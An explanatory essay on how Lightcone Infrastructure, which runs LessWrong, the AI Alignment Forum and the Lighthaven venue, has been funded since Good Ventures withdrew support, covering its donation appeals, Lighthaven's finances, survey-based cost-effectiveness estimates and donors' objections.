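Habryka thought "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna either didn't value the dropped areas, feared for their public reputation, or found the areas "weird" in some way that would burden them more. Moskovitz answered that he generally believed all the areas were valuable, at least in expectation, and that the guess about reputation and weirdness was basically right. He later withdrew this answer because readers kept taking it to mean he cared only about publicity. He said that energy, attention, stress and political influence also limited him more than money did.

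Habryka was largely right that cost-effectiveness was not the deciding factor, since both Good Ventures and Moskovitz admitted that they were giving up good opportunities. Reputation explains less of the decision, because Moskovitz's unhappiness about paying for platforms would make sense even if no journalist found out who had paid. He also doubted how well the community used money, which is at least close to a judgment about effectiveness. A few months later, Habryka wrote that "mostly non-epistemic factors" had stopped his funders, but that describes Open Philanthropy's staff better than it describes Moskovitz, whose grants they recommended.

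The two men also disagreed about what would happen to the rest of the field's funding. Habryka argued that open discussion of strange questions had attracted donors like Tallinn, and he expected fewer of them if that discussion stopped. Moskovitz had watched the movement become less and less appealing to other funders and thought the strangeness was part of the reason. Neither had much evidence beyond the donors he knew. They agreed that the field needed more than one large funder, and Moskovitz accepted a good deal of responsibility for the time it had lost. He wrote that when FTX appeared, it had felt as if the shortage of large funders was being solved.

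Lightcone might have lost some or all of this money anyway. Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy wrote that Good Ventures made its decision before his organisation had decided whether to keep funding Lightcone, or by how much, and that he wasn't sure what it would have decided. Given the 2023 exit grant, a smaller renewal limited to LessWrong and the forum seems at least as likely as a return to the 2022 level.

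### Coefficient Giving's position in 2026

The restriction came from Good Ventures, so Open Philanthropy could in principle still recommend Lightcone to other donors. Berger invited such donors to get in touch, and Berger (2025), *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, later described a major change of direction as Good Ventures approached its intended level of spending. Habryka doubted that new donors would help, because he expected Open Philanthropy's staff to keep worrying about Moskovitz's reputation whoever was paying. He thought a large new donor would do better to hire some of the staff away. Moskovitz hoped that other donors would make Open Philanthropy more independent of him, and offered to leave its board.

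In October 2025 Good Ventures said it would again consider funding some of the work it had ruled out, including digital minds, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy, and a few smaller areas such as research on humanity's long-term future. It did not name rationality community building. Two months later Habryka wrote that Open Philanthropy, by then called Coefficient Giving, still seemed to have "some kind of blacklist" that covered Lightcone, and he expected this to last at least through 2026. Newer grant programmes for AI safety did not replace the lost funding, because they paid for research and not for the places where researchers publish it.

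Coefficient Giving has meanwhile been spending far more on AI safety, the forum's subject, than Lightcone ever received. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page for applicants to a research training programme, puts the funder's technical AI safety grants at more than $150 million in 2025. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far was $160 million to a single research organisation. That is more than 100 times the yearly cost of running LessWrong and the forum, which is a little over $1 million.

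## How has Lightcone paid its way since 2024, and is the case for donating sound?

Lightcone has relied mainly on private donations since 2024, but the first large gifts came in 2023, after FTX had collapsed and as Open Philanthropy was starting to withdraw. The cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb, a co-founder of Ripple, gave $1 million each. Scott Alexander gave $100,000 and Patrick LaVictoire gave $50,000. The two largest gifts would have covered about eight months at Lightcone's reduced spending of $3 million a year.

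### The appeal of late 2024

By late 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank, less than a month's spending. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka asked the public for $3 million to cover the next twelve months. He expected to need only about $2 million a year after that, because the coming year included two interest payments on Lighthaven instead of one. The first million would last until May and the second until November, when the second interest payment was due. The third would cover that payment and the rest of the year.

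A donor called Drethelin opened the appeal with $150,000, and Lightcone named a garden at Lighthaven after them. A $1,000 gift bought a plaque on a bench, until high demand led Lightcone to raise the price to $2,000. About 600 donors gave just over $2 million in total, an average of more than $3,000 each.

That left Lightcone almost $1 million short. Habryka's fallback was to borrow against a building next to Lighthaven, worth about $1 million, which Lightcone owns outright. But commercial lenders dislike lending to nonprofits and offered poor rates. In mid-2025 SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to effective altruist projects, gave enough that Lightcone didn't need the loan. In 2024 Habryka had thought his work for a sister fund was too serious a conflict of interest for Lightcone to apply to the EA Infrastructure Fund. He doesn't expect a second grant from it, because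 the fund's leadership is changing and he thinks the new leaders will worry more about being associated with Lightcone.

### Lighthaven's share of the bill

Lightcone bought the hotel for $16.5 million and spent roughly $6 million renovating it. Jaan Tallinn provided the mortgage of about $20 million, which covered the purchase and $3.5 million of later costs. Lightcone pays $1 million in interest each year, and the whole principal is due around 2041, when Habryka expects to refinance or sell. He valued the property at $20 million in 2024, but thought most buyers would turn it back into an ordinary hotel and might pay only $15 million.

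He never planned for Lighthaven to cover its costs, because he started it when money for such projects was plentiful. It has both earned and cost far more than he expected. For 2024 he forecast $1 million in revenue and $800,000 in upkeep. The actual figures were $1.8 million and $1.6 million, so the loss after interest was $800,000, as forecast.

Habryka forecast that Lighthaven would break even in 2025, with $2.6 million in revenue, $1.6 million in upkeep and $1 million in interest. According to Lightcone Infrastructure, Lighthaven earned about $3.2 million and spent about $3.6 million, including the interest. Revenue was $600,000 above the forecast but upkeep was $1 million above it, which left donors to cover a loss of $400,000. An earlier summary on Lightcone's donation page put that loss at around $500,000, probably because it assumed less revenue. Habryka elsewhere projected $3.1 million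 in revenue for the year.

About $300,000 of the cost was property tax. Lightcone has applied for an exemption. If it succeeds, it will get that money back, and Lighthaven will come close to breaking even. But upkeep rose with revenue two years in a row, so higher revenue in 2026 might not produce a surplus.

Lighthaven is also losing its largest client, the research training programme MATS, which is moving its summer programme to its own space. MATS paid about $1.2 million for five months in 2025. Habryka still expected revenue to rise by $100,000 to $200,000 in 2026, partly because MATS paid less per day than almost any other client. If MATS stopped booking entirely, Lightcone would need $1.3 million to $1.4 million in new bookings to meet that forecast.

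LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum have nothing comparable to sell. Habryka estimated that advertising would bring in about $40,000 a year, at $2 for every thousand of LessWrong's 20 million page views, while the site costs over $1 million. Lightcone's work outside Lighthaven, including both websites, used about $1.7 million of donations in 2025. Lighthaven's $400,000 loss and the $1 million interest payment deferred from 2024 brought the total to $3.1 million, almost exactly the amount donated that year. Since the appeal had raised just over $2 million, about $1 million probably came from the mid-2025 grants and other gifts.

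### The appeal of December 2025

A year later Lightcone again had less than a month's money in the bank. Habryka aimed to raise $3 million for 2026. With $2 million, Lightcone could carry on as before, take on another major project and hire one or two people. With $1.4 million it would have to mortgage the building next door, which would cost about $70,000 a year in interest and some lost bookings.

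He expected to close Lightcone and start selling Lighthaven if the fundraiser brought in less than $1.4 million. He promised to find a good home for LessWrong's content but did not think he would want to run the site for long on a much smaller budget. When a reader asked why the progress bar marked $1 million but not $1.4 million, he replied that $1.4 million was not a natural milestone, because reaching it would still mean major cuts.

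SFF offered to add 12.5 cents to every dollar donated, up to $325,000 on donations of $2.6 million. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Lightcone Infrastructure* lists two amounts from SFF's 2025 round, $661,000 and $650,000. The $650,000 is exactly a quarter of $2.6 million, so it is probably the matching offer before Tallinn's deduction for the FTX settlement halved it.

The total raised by the appeal is unclear. The latest figure on Lightcone Infrastructure's page at the donation site Every.org is $1,458,355 from 69 supporters, just above the level at which Habryka expected to close. Others probably gave by other routes, since the previous appeal had about 600 donors. Lightcone Infrastructure's page on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, shows $82,005. Most of that money probably belongs to an earlier appeal, because the page describes a charity that Habryka was still setting up, so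 adding the two figures would be a mistake.

Habryka hoped that AI companies' employees would soon have much more to give away. He gave Anthropic a 35% chance of going public in 2026, and thought its staff might be trying to give away more than $5 billion a year by the end of 2026. It is unclear whether any of that money has reached Lightcone.

Habryka does not want more than 40 to 50% of Lightcone's funding to come from people at the leading AI companies, apart from DeepMind's safety staff, whom he considers more independent. One reader thought that twenty or more employees who disagreed with each other would be a safer source of funding than one foundation. Habryka agreed, but said he also regretted relying so much on Open Philanthropy. He expected people in the same social circle to hold similar views, and feared that Lightcone would feel pressure not to contradict them.

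### What Open Philanthropy's surveys measured

Habryka's best numerical evidence that Lightcone deserves donations comes from two surveys by Open Philanthropy. It surveyed people it thought were doing promising work on AI safety and other global catastrophic risks, and asked which organisations, people and programmes had helped them enter the field or do better work. About 200 people answered in 2020 and about 350 in 2023.

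For the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy gave more weight to respondents whose work it expected to matter more, and estimated what each organisation had spent per point of impact. LessWrong's figure was $46, second to $9 for SPARC, a summer programme for gifted secondary school students. Volunteers do most of SPARC's work, however, and the estimate left out the value of their time. The careers charity 80,000 Hours came to $88, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the EA Forum together to $223, and CFAR, then LessWrong's parent organisation, to $273. The list is incomplete, because Open Philanthropy chose organisations partly by how easily it could get their budgets. Habryka also removed one organisation, at its request, that had done worse than LessWrong.

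Open Philanthropy shared only how often respondents to the 2023 survey put something among their four most important influences. Habryka divided these counts by rough estimates of what each project had spent between 2020 and early 2023. He called this "an abuse of numbers", and his arithmetic also contains a slip. His results imply about three and a quarter years of spending for 80,000 Hours and the effective altruism conferences, but about three and a half for Lightcone and slightly more for university groups. The last column below uses three and a quarter years for all of them.

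| Project | Mentions | Estimated yearly budget | Mentions per $1 million, Habryka | Mentions per $1 million, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 55 | $2.3 million | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| 80,000 Hours | 125 | $6 million | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| University groups | 90 | $5 million | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 70 | $6 million | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The correction slightly favours Lightcone and leaves the order unchanged. But Lightcone's lead depends on its estimated budget, and if it spent about $2.65 million a year, 80,000 Hours would match it. Lightcone's 55 mentions are 40 for LessWrong plus 15 for its other work, so they may count some respondents twice. They also leave out 45 mentions of Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, though, much of which people read on LessWrong. Habryka concluded only that Lightcone was competitive with the best projects by this narrow measure,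 which seems about right.

Neither survey has a separate figure for the AI Alignment Forum. The respondents include the kind of researchers who use it, so some of LessWrong's credit presumably belongs to the forum, but we can't tell how much. Eli Rose, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker, however, wrote that both sites had been strongly positive for bringing people and knowledge into AI safety. The surveys also contain almost no information about Lighthaven, which was barely open when the second one ended.

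In 2025 Habryka suggested multiplying his earlier estimates of LessWrong's value by about 1.5, because visits and page views had risen by around 65%. But he also wrote that automated visits by AI agents had probably doubled the apparent increase. Correcting for that would reduce the multiplier to about 1.3, and even that holds only if the site's value rises in proportion to its traffic.

### Possible harm

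Rose thought the method broadly made sense but probably missed most of the harm. Open Philanthropy asked about bad influences, but it had invited people because they were now doing promising work. Someone whom LessWrong had put off AI safety altogether would not have been invited.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group that wrote *AI 2027*, thought Lightcone might have done great harm. If politicians' willingness to take AI risk seriously depends on whether they associate it with respected professors or with "nerdy weirdos", the world might have been better off without LessWrong. He could also imagine that Lightcone had prevented human extinction. Because nobody could settle such questions, he gave more weight to Lightcone's honesty and LessWrong's direct benefits, and he and his wife donated $10,000. This is a reasonable way to decide, but it helps little in comparing Lightcone with other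 honest organisations.

Another donor made a more testable complaint, that the new LessWrong had drawn discussion away from individual blogs, where it had been better. A commenter with ties to Lightcone's staff checked this on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog. It had 284 comments in the first three months of 2017, before the relaunch, and 259 in two months of 2020 on a series he also published on LessWrong. Comments on LessWrong more than doubled the total for that series. This covers only one popular writer, and comment counts don't measure quality, which was the donor's main concern.

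### The value of one more donation

Rose doubted that extra money would help LessWrong much, because even if past spending achieved a lot, the next dollar might not do as much. Habryka answered a similar doubt by pointing out that Lightcone was heading for bankruptcy, so donations would decide whether LessWrong had a team at all. He thought people should judge donations on that basis.

The case for donating depends on how much Lightcone has already raised. Until it has enough to stay open, a donation helps preserve two working websites, and their past record is a fair guide to the donation's value. Beyond about $2 million, a donation mostly pays for new projects and hires, and Rose's doubts apply in full. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a similar distinction in 2024. He gave $3,000 because he had benefited from LessWrong, but thought that money beyond the $3 million Lightcone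 then needed would probably do more good elsewhere. Individual donors can't easily tell which purpose their money will serve, because that depends on how much everyone else gives.

Even if Lightcone closed, not everything the sites provide would be lost. One donor expected the community to survive elsewhere in a diminished form, perhaps on Substack. Rose also thought it reasonable to argue that the same discussions would be better on another platform.

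Donors can also disagree about what AI safety needs. One reviewer used invented numbers to explain why they preferred groups that work on AI policy. Suppose there are ten kinds of AI safety work, each worth one point, and Lightcone makes all of them 20% better. A donation to Lightcone is then worth two points, twice as much as funding average work. But if good policy work is worth five points, it is still the better choice. This seems a fair way to think about the forum too, because its value depends on how much the research its members publish there will matter.

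The case for keeping the two websites open is sound for anyone who considers that research important. Habryka goes further and claims that no organisation has reduced the risk from AI more cheaply. He admitted that he could not say this with great confidence, and the surveys are too rough to support it.

### Samin's objections

Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, recommends against donating to Lightcone, and Habryka included the recommendation in his 2025 appeal. Samin wrote that some donors regretted their gifts after learning more about Lightcone's policies, and he accused Habryka of putting personal conflicts above shared goals. He also argued that LessWrong costs much less to run than Lightcone spends, and that the site's writers deserve most of the credit for its value.

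Samin's most concrete example concerned Lighthaven, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken at an event. Samin argued that Lighthaven was an impartial venue, and that people should no more donate to it than to a hotel. Habryka called this extremely misleading. He said Lightcone looks for clients whose work it values and charges more, sometimes enormously more, for events it thinks will do harm. The event's organisers had invited Altman, and Habryka did not want to ban events for inviting people he disagreed with.

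Samin then quoted Habryka's 2024 statement that he would rent to AI companies for "a fair price (and maybe somewhat more as a tax)". Habryka said his policy had not changed. He said he would probably give DeepMind's alignment team a discount, charge Anthropic's a little extra, and charge an OpenAI team working on more powerful AI much more. The two statements are compatible, but a donor who had read only the first would reasonably have expected a small surcharge. A written policy would help, because Habryka decides case by case and donors cannot check what he charges.

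For donors who mainly want to support the AI Alignment Forum, the objection about costs matters more than the one about Altman. Samin is right that Lightcone spends much more than LessWrong costs. He is also right that LessWrong's writers deserve much of the credit, but writers alone did not keep the first LessWrong well maintained.

### Paying for one project without the others

Several donors wanted to choose which project they paid for. One would have happily recommended Lighthaven but doubted that LessWrong did any good, and wanted Lightcone to split into two or three organisations. Another gave $500 to support LessWrong but didn't give more, partly because they believed most of the money would go to Lighthaven. After Habryka and a colleague explained that Lighthaven was expected to cover its ordinary costs, the donor doubled the gift.

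Habryka's main reply is that earmarking would not change how Lightcone spends its money. If Lightcone already plans to spend $1 million on LessWrong and receives $300,000 for LessWrong alone, it can use the $300,000 there and move the same amount of other money to Lighthaven. Earmarks would matter only if they exceeded what Lightcone already planned to spend, which he thought very unlikely. He compared Lightcone to Google, whose shareholders cannot invest in DeepMind alone. He does take donors' preferences into account, so donors have reason to state them when giving.

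He is right about earmarking, but his point does not answer the proposal for separate organisations. A separate LessWrong could raise its own money without helping to pay Lighthaven's mortgage. But it would lose the staff who move between the projects and any future profit from Lighthaven.

Joint funding was expensive for LessWrong's supporters in 2025, because $1.4 million of the $3.1 million in donations went to Lighthaven's loss and the deferred interest. Without the deferred payment, about a fifth of donations would have gone to Lighthaven. If LessWrong and the forum still cost a little over $1 million a year, about half of each donation would then go to them and the remainder to Lightcone's other projects.
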